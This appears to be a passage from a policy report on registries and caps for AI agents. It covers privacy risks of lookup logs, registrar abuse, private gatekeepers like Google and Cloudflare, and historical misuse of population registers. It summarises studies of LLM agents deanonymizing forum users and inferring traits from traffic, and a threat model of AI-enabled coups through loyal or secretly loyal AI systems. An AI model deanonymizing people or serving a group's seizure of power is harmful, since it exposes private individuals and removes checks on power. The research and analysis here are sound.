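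The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), expressly includes machine learning and cryptography. Supporters such as Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute object to requiring a government "permission slip" to develop and use AI tools. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which defends the powers of local governments, counters that such a right does not override legitimate reasons for regulation, such as protecting children or older people from harm.

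Montana's law is in force. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) listed similar bills, at various stages as of May, in Ohio, South Carolina, Virginia and New Hampshire, which had two. One of the New Hampshire bills passed the House in March, but the Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May, according to the docket for the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

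A state cap could survive a law like Montana's if a court found that preventing job displacement is a compelling interest and that no narrower measure, such as support for people who lose work, would achieve it. A state could defend checks at payment firms more easily than monitoring of home computers, because payment checks leave private computing alone. Congress could still create a federal registry, since a state statute cannot override federal law.

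## What registry records reveal about the people behind the agents

Every permit check at a shop, bank or website can produce a record, even though the check leaves people's own computers alone. Suppose a man's agent orders a repeat prescription from an online pharmacy, and the law requires the pharmacy to look the agent up first. The agent's registry entry might consist of a number, an expiry date and the man's name. The registrar may also log the lookup, recording that this pharmacy asked about this agent at 8.40 on Tuesday. The pharmacy has its own records of what the agent ordered, where the parcel went and which card was charged.

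Of the three records, the registry entry usually reveals the least and may stay the same for a year. The lookup log grows every time the agent deals with a company, although a registrar could answer the pharmacy's question without recording it. The pharmacy's records are the most detailed, but it would have most of them without a registry, and they cover only its own customers.

A stable identifier lets people link records from different services. If an agent shows the number 4471 to a pharmacy, a bank and a bookshop, anyone who obtains their records can match them by that number. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, discuss this problem in China's national identity system for agents, which some of them helped to build. Services in that system record each verified request, and an agent has the same identifier everywhere. Companies that pool their records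 can therefore build a profile of an agent, and courts can demand the records too.

The system never gives those companies the principal's name. But He and colleagues concede that an agent can reveal its principal through its actions, for example by booking one household's appointments. The pharmacy could identify the principal from the delivery address alone.

A registrar that logs lookups can learn about a person more easily than companies that pool their records, because it receives all the lookups. Using different agents for different purposes wouldn't protect the person much either. To enforce a cap on agents per holder, the registrar has to know which agents belong to the same person, and one agency in the Chinese system can already link all of a person's agents under a pseudonym.

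### From no trace to every message

He and colleagues use the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a verified record tied to an agent's identity. A system's designers can choose how detailed that record is. Suppose the agent visits the pharmacy in a single session. It makes six calls, or requests, such as searching for a medicine or paying, and exchanges 40 messages with the pharmacy's own agent.

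| Level of detail | Records of the visit | What it adds to tracing | What it adds to profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0 | Nothing, so the pharmacy relies on ordinary evidence such as the card payment | Nothing |
| One per session | 1 | Which agent connected, and when | Which organisations a person's agents deal with, and how often |
| One per call | 6 | Which agent made a particular request, such as the payment | The course of each visit, such as a search without a purchase |
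| One per message | 40 | Proof that the agent sent a particular message | The conversation itself, if someone keeps the signed messages |

More detailed records make it easier to attribute an action to an agent, but also easier to link the agent's dealings over time. The Chinese system keeps one record per call for services that require it. Checking every call lets a revocation take effect at the next call, so a pharmacy can stop a revoked agent before it pays. If the pharmacy checks only once per session, the agent may be able to finish the order.

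Enforcing a cap on the number of agents requires much less detail. One check at the start of each session is enough to show that an agent has a valid permit, as long as sessions can't stay open for weeks. More detailed records would help if the man disputed the payment, but the pharmacy could keep those itself without sending them to the registrar.

Extra detail doesn't always improve tracing. In the Chinese system, sub-agents can share their parent agent's cryptographic key, and He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can then tell from the records which agent acted. Shared keys don't hinder profiling in the same way, because all of those agents work for the same person.

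V.C. Sajjanar, the police commissioner of Hyderabad, India, wants more detail than any level in the table would provide. In February 2026 he called for every AI agent to have a unique digital identity and for detailed logs of the data it accesses, the files it changes and the information it shares, according to Telangana Today's *Unchecked AI agents raise serious safety concerns* (2026). He compared the identity to an employee's ID card. "Every such movement must be recorded," Lokmat Times quoted him as saying.

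His reasons were that agents can make thousands of decisions within minutes, that criminals might hijack them, and that an agent's wrong decision on the stock market could lose a fortune in seconds. The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad police commissioner cautions people against ‘agentic AI’* reported that he also wanted agents to ask for human permission before making crucial decisions.

Detailed logs make sense in banks, hospitals and industry. If an agent changes a patient's dose, the hospital should be able to find out which agent did it and when. But a personal agent opens its owner's letters, bank statements and photographs. A log of every file it opened would show what the owner had been reading at home, even on days when the agent dealt with nobody else. She might find such a log useful on her own computer, but she would have good reason to object if the police or a registrar kept it.

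### One week of lookups

Now suppose a warehouse worker has two registered agents, one for health matters and one for correspondence. The registrar keeps one record per session, with the name of the organisation that looked the agent up. It stores no messages, prices or documents. This is her week:

| Time | Agent | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 7.50 | Health | Orthopaedic clinic |
| Monday, 18.10 | Health | Pharmacy |
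| Wednesday, 12.35 | Correspondence | Warehouse workers' union |
| Thursday, 8.05 | Health | Orthopaedic clinic |
| Thursday, 12.40 | Correspondence | Warehouse workers' union |
| Friday, 16.20 | Correspondence | Employment law firm |

An observer would probably conclude that she has hurt herself at work and is preparing a claim against her employer. The health agent's lookups alone suggest only a bad back or knee, and the correspondence agent's suggest only a dispute at work. The observer needs both sets to guess at an injury claim. The registrar has both and can link them, because it must know that the two agents have the same holder. If the employer got hold of the log, it could find out about the claim before the law firm had written to it.

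The observer could also be wrong. She might have been booking appointments for her father, asking the union about a discount on car insurance and getting help with a friend's contract. Agents also contact many organisations that their principals never use, such as the airlines an agent checked for the Lisbon trip but didn't book with. A wrong guess could still hurt her, because an employer that suspects a claim may decide not to renew her contract, and she can't correct a conclusion nobody has told her about.

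Removing her name from the log would give her only limited protection, because a colleague who drove her to the clinic on Monday and saw her on the phone to the union on Wednesday could look for a holder whose records match both events.

### Phone, location and card records

Stanford computer scientists Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell tested this kind of inference on the phone logs of more than 800 volunteers, collected through an app, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The logs covered over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, and showed numbers, times and lengths but no content. One volunteer had called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device, and the researchers inferred that this person probably had an irregular heartbeat. They inferred that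 another volunteer, who had called a gun dealer and a manufacturer's support line, probably owned a semiautomatic rifle.

Calls to sensitive organisations were common. In preliminary results from Web Policy (2014), 57% of participants had called a health service at least once, 30% a pharmacy, 10% a legal service and 8% a religious organisation.

To identify whose phone numbers they had, the researchers first ran cheap automated and manual searches, which matched 82% of the numbers to an identity, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). They also correctly inferred the current city of 57% of participants, mainly from the businesses those participants called. A registrar could skip the identity matching, because each clinic or law firm would identify itself when it looked up an agent.

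The researchers called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" in a passage that Boing Boing (2016) reprinted. The heart patient and the gun owner are individual cases. They show that such inferences are possible, but provide little evidence of how often an observer who made thousands of them would be right.

Two larger studies examined records that contain no names. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) used fifteen months of mobile phone location data for 1.5 million people. The data gave each person's location hourly, and only as precisely as the phone company's antennas allowed, but four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) used three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. Four points singled out 90% of them, and knowing the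 price of a purchase made this easier.

Singling someone out means that only one person in the data fits the four points. An observer still has to know those points from somewhere else, as the warehouse worker's colleague does. Lookups may also vary more than locations in how much they reveal, since thousands of agents might contact a large online shop in the same minute, while only one might contact a small clinic. Even so, the worker's week contains six lookups, each with an organisation and a time.

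The far larger number of people in a national registry would do little to protect any one of them from being identified. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* found that people's movements remain highly distinctive even in data on that scale.

### Language models and agents' traffic

Until recently, identifying someone from ordinary text took a skilled investigator hours, so few people were worth the trouble. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed the direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts and asked the agent to search the web for each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time, and each search cost only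 $1 to $4.

Lermen and colleagues point out that these users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles may never have cared much about anonymity. The method also needs text, so it would work on the messages that a law firm's website keeps, but a bare list of lookups contains little text to analyze. This is a good reason to keep records per session rather than per message, even in a system without names.

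Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) worked with data much closer to a lookup log. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* studies agents that run on a user's own machine and search the web to answer questions. An internet provider can't read the encrypted pages, but it can often see which websites the agent visits. The researchers took invented people from an existing dataset that lists 32 traits for each, such as age, religion and employment status. They had a language model write a simulated week of questions for each person, in seven sessions, and gave another model the list of websites the agent visited.

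The model inferred 6 to 10 traits fairly accurately from three sessions for most of the 35 people in the test. From seven sessions it usually inferred 12 to 14, and in some cases 19. It did best on health insurance, veteran status and employment, and worse on lifestyle and personality.

Real people's traits would probably be harder to infer. The researchers chose five traits for each invented person and had the questions reflect them. Invented people are also likely to be more consistent than real ones, who look things up for their children as well as for themselves. But the model also inferred some traits beyond the chosen five, though usually less well.

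If every website had to check permits, the registrar would receive nearly the same list of websites as the internet provider in this experiment. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another company, can hide that list from the provider but wouldn't hide it from the registrar, because the websites would send the registrar the permit numbers.

Jeong and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the users' questions from the websites, and their results suggest that some obvious precautions would achieve little. Adding visit times did not consistently improve the reconstructions, so a registrar that deleted the times but kept the organisations' names would still hold the more revealing data. Hiding 60% of the websites barely affected how well the model recovered the purpose of a question. However, these agents visited dozens of websites for each question. If only payment firms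 and a few shops had to check permits, the registry's log would contain far fewer entries.

The agents people use can also reveal their occupations. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise 50 agents from the size and timing of encrypted traffic, and it picked the right one about 87% of the time. They then inferred each person's occupation from the mix of agents that person used, since a programmer and a medical researcher tend to rely on different ones. The top three guesses from 12 broad categories of occupation included the right one for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real participants. Three random guesses would succeed 25% of the time if all the categories were equally common.

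The accuracy of the guesses closely tracked how well the program recognised the agents. A registry entry that names the product would remove that source of error. Legislators could leave the product's name out, since counting agents doesn't require it.

AI agents may also make such attacks easier to prepare. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) describes a system in which agents browse real websites while imitating different kinds of people. An attacker could use the resulting traffic to train a program that recognises how people browse, without collecting data from real users.

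### Self-censorship

Records can affect people even if nobody ever reads them. A worker who thinks her employer might see the lookup log may decide not to contact the union. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for this kind of caution in the views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles over 32 months. The period spanned June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's revelations about American mass surveillance. Views fell abruptly after the revelations, and the longer trend also changed. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, compared Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners before and after the same revelations. Searches fell most for terms that people considered sensitive both personally and in relation to the government.

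Neither study can establish the cause with certainty. The news reached everyone at about the same time, so there was no similar group who hadn't heard it. Penney tracked less sensitive articles for comparison, but interest in terrorism could have declined for other reasons, such as a conflict dropping out of the news. Both studies used totals, which don't show whether someone stopped reading out of fear or read about the subject elsewhere.

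Applying these results to agents takes some guesswork. Reading about terrorism is optional for most people, while someone who needs a prescription will probably order it whatever the registrar records. The worker could also phone the union herself, which would keep the union out of the log. But she would lose the agent's help in the matters where she most wants privacy, and she would have no such option if websites also required people to prove that they are human.

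### What a safety check would reveal

A registrar could learn far more if it had to approve agents as well as count them. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan, Kolt and others, proposes giving agents identifiers so that people know what they are dealing with. One critic reads this as meaning that an agent would receive an ID only after someone had judged its model, knowledge and instructions to be safe, since all three affect its behavior. The critic argues that the issuer would therefore have to learn everything the agent knows about its owner and everything she has asked it to do, which could include her illnesses, her travel plans and whom she is dating.

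Companies and governments already know much of this, but the issuer would have it in one place and could analyse it immediately. The critic doubts that governments would leave such a role to an independent body, and worries most about countries where nobody could force the issuer to disclose what it does.

The simplest reply to the objection about vetting is to leave out the safety check. The registrar doesn't need to know an agent's instructions to enforce a cap or trace agents, so this fully answers the objection for registries with only those aims.

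If a government requires safety checks, testing only the model, at the developer, would protect users' privacy but miss harm caused by their instructions. A user could tell a well-tested shopping agent to buy stolen card numbers. Vetting her instructions might not prevent this either, because she could submit harmless ones and change them an hour later. The issuer would have to read her instructions continually to keep up, which would be a serious intrusion on her privacy and would catch only the few people careless enough to put a crime in writing.

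Another option is to minimise the data that reaches the registrar. A separate tester could examine the agent and report only whether it passed. The registrar would then learn very little, but the tester would see everything that worried the critic, so somebody would have to make sure the tester deleted the material and did not share it with the registrar.

The critic's argument is therefore strong against a registry that vets personal instructions and weak against one that only issues permits. The critic would exempt personal agents, but a cap with that exemption would no longer be comprehensive. Leaving out the safety check also wouldn't stop the registrar from logging lookups. The warehouse worker's registrar never saw her agents' instructions but could still guess from the lookups that she was about to make a claim. Preventing that would require either a law against keeping lookup records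 or a system that lets companies check a permit without telling the registrar whose it is.

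## How control over registration becomes control over people

Even a registrar that keeps no lookup records has power over people, because it decides whose agents may run. Suppose a woman publishes a local newsletter in a country where every agent needs a permit. One of her agents pays the printer and freelancers, another sends the newsletter to subscribers, and a third answers their letters. She reports that the interior minister's brother has won a suspicious road contract. An official who wanted to punish her could refuse her permits, give her fewer, attach conditions to them or withdraw them. The official could also exempt the minister's friends from rules that bind her.

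### Admission

The registrar admits applicants who meet the law's requirements, but an official can still abuse this power by delaying applications instead of refusing them. If the woman's permits come up for renewal in April, the official can ask for proof of address, then for a certified copy of it, and leave the application undecided until everyone has forgotten the road. She never gets a decision that she could challenge in court. A legal deadline would help, especially if permits became valid automatically when it passed. Publishing waiting times for each type of applicant could show whether newspapers wait longer than bakeries.

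Registration requirements can also shut out people nobody meant to exclude, such as a refugee still waiting for identity papers. The number of refusals would be a poor measure of this exclusion, because people who expect to be refused often don't apply.

### Allocation and scarcity

A registrar that can issue unlimited permits has to find a reason to turn someone down. Under a cap, it can say that no permits are left, which will often be true.

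Suppose 12 million people apply for 10 million permits, one each. The registrar must turn down one applicant in six, so a single refusal proves nothing. If 1,200 of the applicants are journalists, about 200 of them would be refused in an honest lottery, and 300 refusals would be very strong evidence of cheating. But at a local paper with six reporters, an honest lottery would lead to one refusal on average, and to three or more about 6% of the time. An official could therefore probably punish one newsroom without the refusals being statistically detectable.

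A lottery that outsiders can check would prevent this. However, a government may want hospitals to get permits before call centres, and then somebody has to judge who deserves them. Those judgments are worth a lot of money, because a bookkeeping firm with a thousand permits can take on far more clients than a rival with a hundred. Both firms may avoid criticising the government in the months before the next allocation, even if no official threatens them. Publishing how many permits each company holds would at least expose a minister who favoured friends, without revealing anything about private individuals.

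### Conditions

A registrar can also attach conditions to a permit, often for good reasons. The draft AI AGENT Act from Senator Mark Warner's office would let the FTC set special terms for agents in particular commercial settings, including how much access they get, based on the risks to privacy, financial security and personal safety. An agent that can transfer someone's pension should face stricter terms than one that reorders household supplies.

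A vaguer condition would be more dangerous. If the law barred agents from spreading false information, the registrar would have to decide whether the road story was true. Even a neutral-looking rule can have a narrow target. A limit of 500 emails a day per agent would hurt the newsletter but not a television station. Conditions are fairly easy to monitor if the law requires the registrar to publish them and forbids special ones for individual holders.

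### Revocation as an off-switch

Hadfield first argues for an off-switch for the largest AI models. Governments know little about what these models can do, because the companies that build them hold most of that knowledge. One developer might disclose a dangerous capability that other developers haven't yet tested for. If buyers have to check that a model's registration is valid, the government can quickly halt the use of such models by suspending their registrations while it investigates. For agents, she adds that the threat of losing registration encourages proper training and lawful conduct.

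Speed matters because an agent could empty hundreds of pensioners' bank accounts overnight, and a court order the following month would come too late to help them.

The same speed makes revocation dangerous for the newsletter. Suppose an official withdraws all three of the woman's permits on a Thursday, citing suspected fraud, though nobody has charged her with a crime. The bank's next permit check fails, so the printer doesn't get paid, and the email service rejects Friday's issue. Even if a court restores the permits in September, the freelancers will have found other work and many subscribers will have left.

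She could phone the bank and send the emails herself, and today most people could manage without agents. The power to revoke permits grows as doing without agents becomes harder, for example because bank branches close or one person with agents now does the work of a staff of five. A blind man whose agent reads his letters and fills in his forms might lose more than she does if his permit is revoked.

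The damage also depends on whether the registrar can act against an agent, a model or a person. If it revokes one faulty agent, the woman can replace it within the hour. If it suspends a model, everyone who uses that model has to switch to another, so suspension is a poor way to target a single critic. The registrar has the most power over her if it can bar her from holding any permit. Hadfield's reasons concern dangerous models and misbehaving agents, so they give little support to banning a person. A ban has some justification when the owner's instructions caused the harm, since a new agent would get the same instructions, but a court could impose that ban after convicting the owner.

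The woman will notice that her agents have stopped, but she may take it for a technical fault. A duty to notify her and give a reason would let her contest the decision, and published totals for each reason might show a questionable rise in decisions citing "suspected fraud".

### Exemptions and AI-enabled coups

Some exemptions from a cap are almost certain. An army would not want to tell a civilian registrar how many agents it runs, and it would resist any limit that foreign armies didn't share. Police forces and intelligence agencies would make similar arguments, and large firms might ask to exempt agents they use only internally.

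Suppose a country's people and companies run 30 million agents and its government runs one million. If a cap limits the public to ten million agents but exempts the government, the public's advantage falls from 30 to one to ten to one. If the government then expands to five million, the advantage falls to two to one. The number of agents is a crude measure of power, since one agent may be far more capable than another, but the government would also be free to improve its agents.

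In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain why this balance could matter. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and civil servants, who could refuse. AI systems that did the same work would remove this check. The paper describes three dangers: leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build secret loyalties into them, and a small group could gain exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A cap that exempts the state would make exclusive access more likely, because it would legally limit everyone else.

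A cap that also bound the state could have the opposite effect. If the interior ministry had to register its agents, parliament could see the number rise from 5,000 to 500,000 and ask what they were for. A committee could receive these totals in confidence without learning what each agent does, which would answer part of the army's objection. But this check would depend on the government counting honestly, and a government planning a coup would have a strong reason to lie.

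Hadshar has since argued that gradual changes, such as rising economic inequality, could be just as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power. Exemptions for large firms fit that concern better than the coup scenario. If a bank can run 200,000 internal agents while a small credit union has to compete for permits, the bank's advantage will grow each year even if no one planned it.

### Google's register of app developers

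Private companies can hold the same powers as a state registrar. Google is making registration compulsory for developers of Android apps. In Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, it began requiring apps from seven app stores to come from verified developers on 30 September 2026, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). The requirement will spread to every country from January 2027 and then, over several months, to every source of apps, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

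The phone itself does the checking, and the rule covers "certified" devices, which come with Google's services. The Hacker News (2026) reported that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, citing a count by F-Droid, an open-source app store that opposes the scheme. Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of installations. According to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026), the purpose is to stop malicious actors from releasing harmful apps anonymously.

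Google lets students and hobbyists register without a fee or government ID, but they may share their apps with no more than 50 devices, a limit that Google has raised from 20, according to Pogorelec. A developer who wants to reach more people through normal installation has to show ID.

Users can still install unregistered apps after turning on a setting, confirming their identity, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours. Google says the delay disrupts scammers who pressure their victims into installing something at once. Keverenge notes that 82% of respondents to a poll by the website Android Authority called the process overkill or said it made Android less open, though readers of a site for Android enthusiasts are not typical users.

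This exception limits Google's power considerably, because developers Google rejects can still reach determined users. A registry that enforced a cap on agents could not offer a similar exception. If shops could accept unregistered agents after a day's wait, everyone the registrar had refused would get around the cap by waiting.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that a gatekeeping system encourages governments to use it. Its example is ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers. Apple removed the app at least partly because of threats from the US government, and Google quickly followed with its own removal. Both companies used their ordinary control over app stores, not developer registration, so the episode is evidence only of how governments treat gatekeepers. EFF also worries that Google could use registration against rival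 app stores, since it would learn who makes which apps and how they distribute them.

EFF made these arguments before Google launched its hobbyist accounts, which reduce the number of people the scheme shuts out. But those accounts do little for someone who has built a popular app for dissidents and doesn't want Google to know who they are. More than 40 organisations made a similar point in an open letter, covered in TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google*. They warned that authoritarian governments could use a database of all Android developers to find their critics.

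### The .agent domain and Cloudflare

Private registration of AI agents is also under way. ICANN, the organisation that oversees top-level domains (the endings of internet addresses, such as .com), is considering who should run .agent. Thirteen applicants want it, according to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*.

One of them is the Agent Community Foundation, a nonprofit. Nemethi (2026) explains in *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* that the foundation would require an identified person or organisation to accept responsibility for the agents behind each name. Anyone could check that this party exists, but its identity could stay private until there was a need to reveal it. The foundation has proposed writing its commitments into its contract with ICANN so that it could not quietly drop them later. That is a useful protection against a registrar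 changing its conditions after people have come to depend on it. Nemethi expects community bids to be evaluated in 2027.

ICANN's founding chair, Esther Dyson, who advises the bid, quotes Nemethi's warning that a commercial winner of .agent would control the naming of every AI agent on the internet, including registration policies and prices. This seems exaggerated, because an agent can work under a .com address or with no domain name at all. Dyson expects .agent to cover mainly agents for individuals and small businesses, and perhaps not a large part of the market. The winner would gain power over people only if banks, shops or the law began to require a .agent name. Dyson would also like every registrant to have liability insurance. Insurers would then help decide who gets a name, and people who couldn't afford the premium would go without one.

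Cloudflare, which protects websites and handles much of their traffic, already runs a programme for recognised agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that generally acts for an individual user and whose platform cryptographically signs its requests. Cloudflare checks the signature, and the agent must comply with Cloudflare's policy. In Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi adds that operators must apply and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes them from the list if their traffic drops off. A person who builds her own agent and uses it twice a year to book flights would struggle to qualify.

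Nemethi calls this both quality control and gatekeeping. He is promoting a rival scheme, but Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift from Guardian to Gatekeeper* raises a related concern about Cloudflare's blocklist of AI bots. Cloudflare updates that list on its own authority while entering the AI business, so it could be tempted to block a competitor. Websites still choose whether to let signed agents in, so Cloudflare has less power than a registrar whose decisions they must obey by law.

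### When a platform enforces a public register

Senator Warner's draft would combine public and private power, because the FTC would run the register and large platforms could enforce it by turning away unregistered providers' agents. If the FTC deregistered a provider, a million customers who had done nothing wrong could lose their agents' access to those platforms at once, though they could move to another provider.

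The draft protects providers better against platforms than against the FTC. A platform that rejects an agent on privacy or security grounds has to explain why and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. It must also send the FTC a report, which is made public with personal details removed, and the provider can appeal to the FTC. The draft only requires the FTC to establish rules and procedures for its own deregistration decisions, though American courts can usually review an agency's final decisions.

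In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) thinks the registration requirement in particular may assume more independence than the FTC now has. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. A commissioner whom the president can fire over one decision is in a poor position to protect a newsletter written by one of the president's critics.

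### Operation Choke Point

Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressured banks to drop certain lawful businesses, is evidence of how officials use powers of this kind. Broughel writes that the department ended it after acknowledging that it was hurting legitimate businesses. He also describes what the crypto industry named Operation Choke Point 2.0, in which the FDIC, a US banking regulator, sent letters urging banks to "pause" before serving crypto clients. In his view, officials worked through banks because no statute allowed them to target these businesses directly.

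Broughel still defends the technique for agents with no owner to fine or jail, because a government may be able to reach only the companies they deal with. Under his two conditions, open rules and a target that nobody defends, a registrar could revoke an agent that uses stolen cards but could not revoke the woman's permits because of the road story.

But a law that allows revocation for suspected fraud meets both of Broughel's conditions, and an official could still apply it to her when the real reason was the road story. A third condition is therefore needed, that someone independent can review each decision as well as the rule behind it.

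A registry would also make this kind of abuse easier. Officials who wanted to cut off a gun dealer had to influence many banks. Any of those banks could refuse or tell a reporter, and the dealer could look for another bank. With a compulsory registry, officials would have to change only one entry. But a changed entry leaves better evidence than a private conversation with a banker, at least if the system records who changed it and the registrar can't delete that record.

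### Appeals, rival registrars and automatic permits

An appeal helps the woman only if her agents keep running in the meantime. Under Warner's draft, a platform may block an agent during the 14 days allowed for repairs, and two weeks without payments or emails could put a small newsletter out of business. A law could keep her permits valid until the appeal ends, except in cases of urgent danger, when a suspension would expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. This would slow the suspension of individual holders. Lawmakers could still let the registrar suspend a dangerous model immediately, since that affects all its users equally and most can switch to another.

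Courts are the best protection against a plainly political revocation, if judges are independent and the registrar has to give reasons. They can do less about a shortage of permits. A judge can order the registrar to treat an applicant fairly, but if there are two million more applicants than permits, that applicant may still lose in a fair draw.

In a system without a cap, competing registrars would solve much of the problem, because someone turned down by one registrar could go to another. Cloudflare has proposed an open format in which anyone can publish a list of agents and website operators can decide whose lists to trust. Hadfield doubts that private schemes are enough for legal accountability. They can govern relations among their own members, but she thinks only public registration can cover outsiders and overcome the division between schemes.

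A cap on permits makes competition among registrars much harder. If five registrars can each issue as many permits as they like, there is no cap, so somebody has to set a quota for each, say two million. That body then has the power that competition was meant to break up. Competition does even less to protect against revocation if every registrar has to honour the same list of banned holders.

Automatic issue removes more of the registrar's discretion. Every adult could receive a permit without applying, much as some countries put citizens on the electoral roll. In a country with eight million adults and a cap of ten million permits, that would leave two million for companies, newspapers and anyone who needs more than one agent. Officials could still favour some applicants over others when issuing those. The woman would be sure of a permit for one agent but would need two more for the newsletter.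 Automatic issue would protect her first permit only if the law also barred the registrar from revoking it without a court's decision.

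## What earlier compulsory registers were used for

Governments have long made people register their homes, cars, companies and phones, and the history of those records gives some idea of how officials might use a registry of AI agents. Using a register for something other than its original purpose is often called function creep. It can be harmless, as when a town uses its list of residents to decide where to build a school, but in a few cases it has helped governments imprison or kill people.

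### The Dutch population register

In the 1930s the Netherlands built a register that followed each resident "from cradle to grave". *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a survey of how governments have misused population data, reports that H. W. Methorst, who ran the national statistics office, promoted it as a way to simplify municipal administration and help social research. Germany occupied the country in 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, the head of the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Roma. These registers helped the police find people who were then deported to the death camps.

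The occupiers also needed people to come forward. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Croes (2006) reports in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* that 160,820 people did and that, as far as he could establish, hardly anyone refused. Clerks copied the answers onto the cards in the existing population register. They also compiled a separate card index of Jews, and the German agency that selected people for deportation received a copy. Mayors had to report later changes.

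About 73% of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Historians disagree about how much of the difference the Dutch register explains. J. C. H. Blom gives great weight to the nearly complete register and to identity cards that were hard to forge. Seltzer and Anderson point out that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think this is most likely because many refugees had avoided registration.

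Croes doubts that registration decided the outcome and concludes that it could at best make persecution easier. Officials registered Jews in the same way everywhere, yet 12% survived in Winschoten, 25% in Amsterdam, 52% in Enschede and 67% in Zeist. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. Nationally, he found no difference in survival between Dutch and German Jews, which weakens the argument from the refugees, although Jews of other nationalities did better.

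The differences in survival between towns show that registered people were not all doomed, but not how much registration mattered, because a factor common to every town could have lowered survival in all of them. Comparing countries doesn't isolate the effect of registration either, because the Netherlands also had a German civilian administration with a strong SS presence, while Belgium and France were under military administration.

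The people who kept the register had some power to refuse. In December 1942 the Germans wanted to use it to call up men for labour in Germany. K. J. Frederiks, the top official at the Dutch interior ministry, forbade this and threatened to resign, according to Wynia's Week's *Afrekening met de Nederlandse paradox in de Holocaust*. Officials had cooperated when the same records were used to register Jews. The staff of an AI agent registry might likewise protect only the people they identify with.

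After the Second World War, the Dutch government removed religion from the population register. An agent registry could easily omit that field too, but a log showing that someone's agent contacted a synagogue every Friday would reveal much the same information.

### The US census and Japanese Americans

The 1940 US census recorded each person's race, and the answers were confidential by law. On 14 November 1941, three weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the presidential adviser John Franklin Carter asked for the figures on people of Japanese descent by county. "The data are all available", he wrote in a message that Anderson and Seltzer quote. The Census Bureau issued its first special tables two days after the attack. It later gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help with the evacuation.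 The internment affected about 120,000 people, according to the ACLU.

The maps contained no names, but the army didn't need them. If a map showed eleven Japanese Americans on a block, soldiers could find them by knocking on doors.

The U.S. Census Bureau also handed over names, although it denied this for decades. In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for the names of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied them within seven days. The stated reason was a threat to President Roosevelt by a man who was already in hospital with schizophrenia. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reported this when the researchers Anderson and Seltzer found the memos in another department's files. They found no sign that the bureau gave out names for other parts of the country.

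All of this was legal by then because Congress had lifted the confidentiality of the census in March 1942, and the bureau had helped to lobby for the change, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The protection returned in 1947. A clause forbidding other uses of a registry would therefore help in ordinary times but might be removed in a crisis, when people need it most.

The block maps also show that totals published as a safeguard against a biased registrar have to be coarse. A street-by-street count of agents that write letters in Arabic could guide a police raid, while the total number of agents in a country endangers nobody.

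### Numbers that people had to show

In 1884 officials counted the people on the San Carlos reservation in Arizona and gave each man a numbered brass tag, with a different shape for each tribe, that he had to wear at all times. Seltzer and Anderson quote an officer's memoir in which a colleague searching for deer poachers lined up the band, walked past silently, looking only at the tags, and picked out the men he wanted.

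Rwanda's colonial administration used a population register and identity cards to classify people as Hutu or Tutsi in the 1930s. Rwanda kept the system after independence, and local offices were still sending the capital monthly reports broken down by ethnic group when the genocide began in April 1994. The killers used the information to plan and carry out murders. Nobody in the 1930s could have foreseen this, so a government's promise about how it will use a register is a poor guide to how the register might be used 60 years later.

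An agent's permit number would work like the tag, except that every shop and website could read it from a distance and keep a record. The danger would be smaller if the number changed often or meant nothing to those who saw it.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

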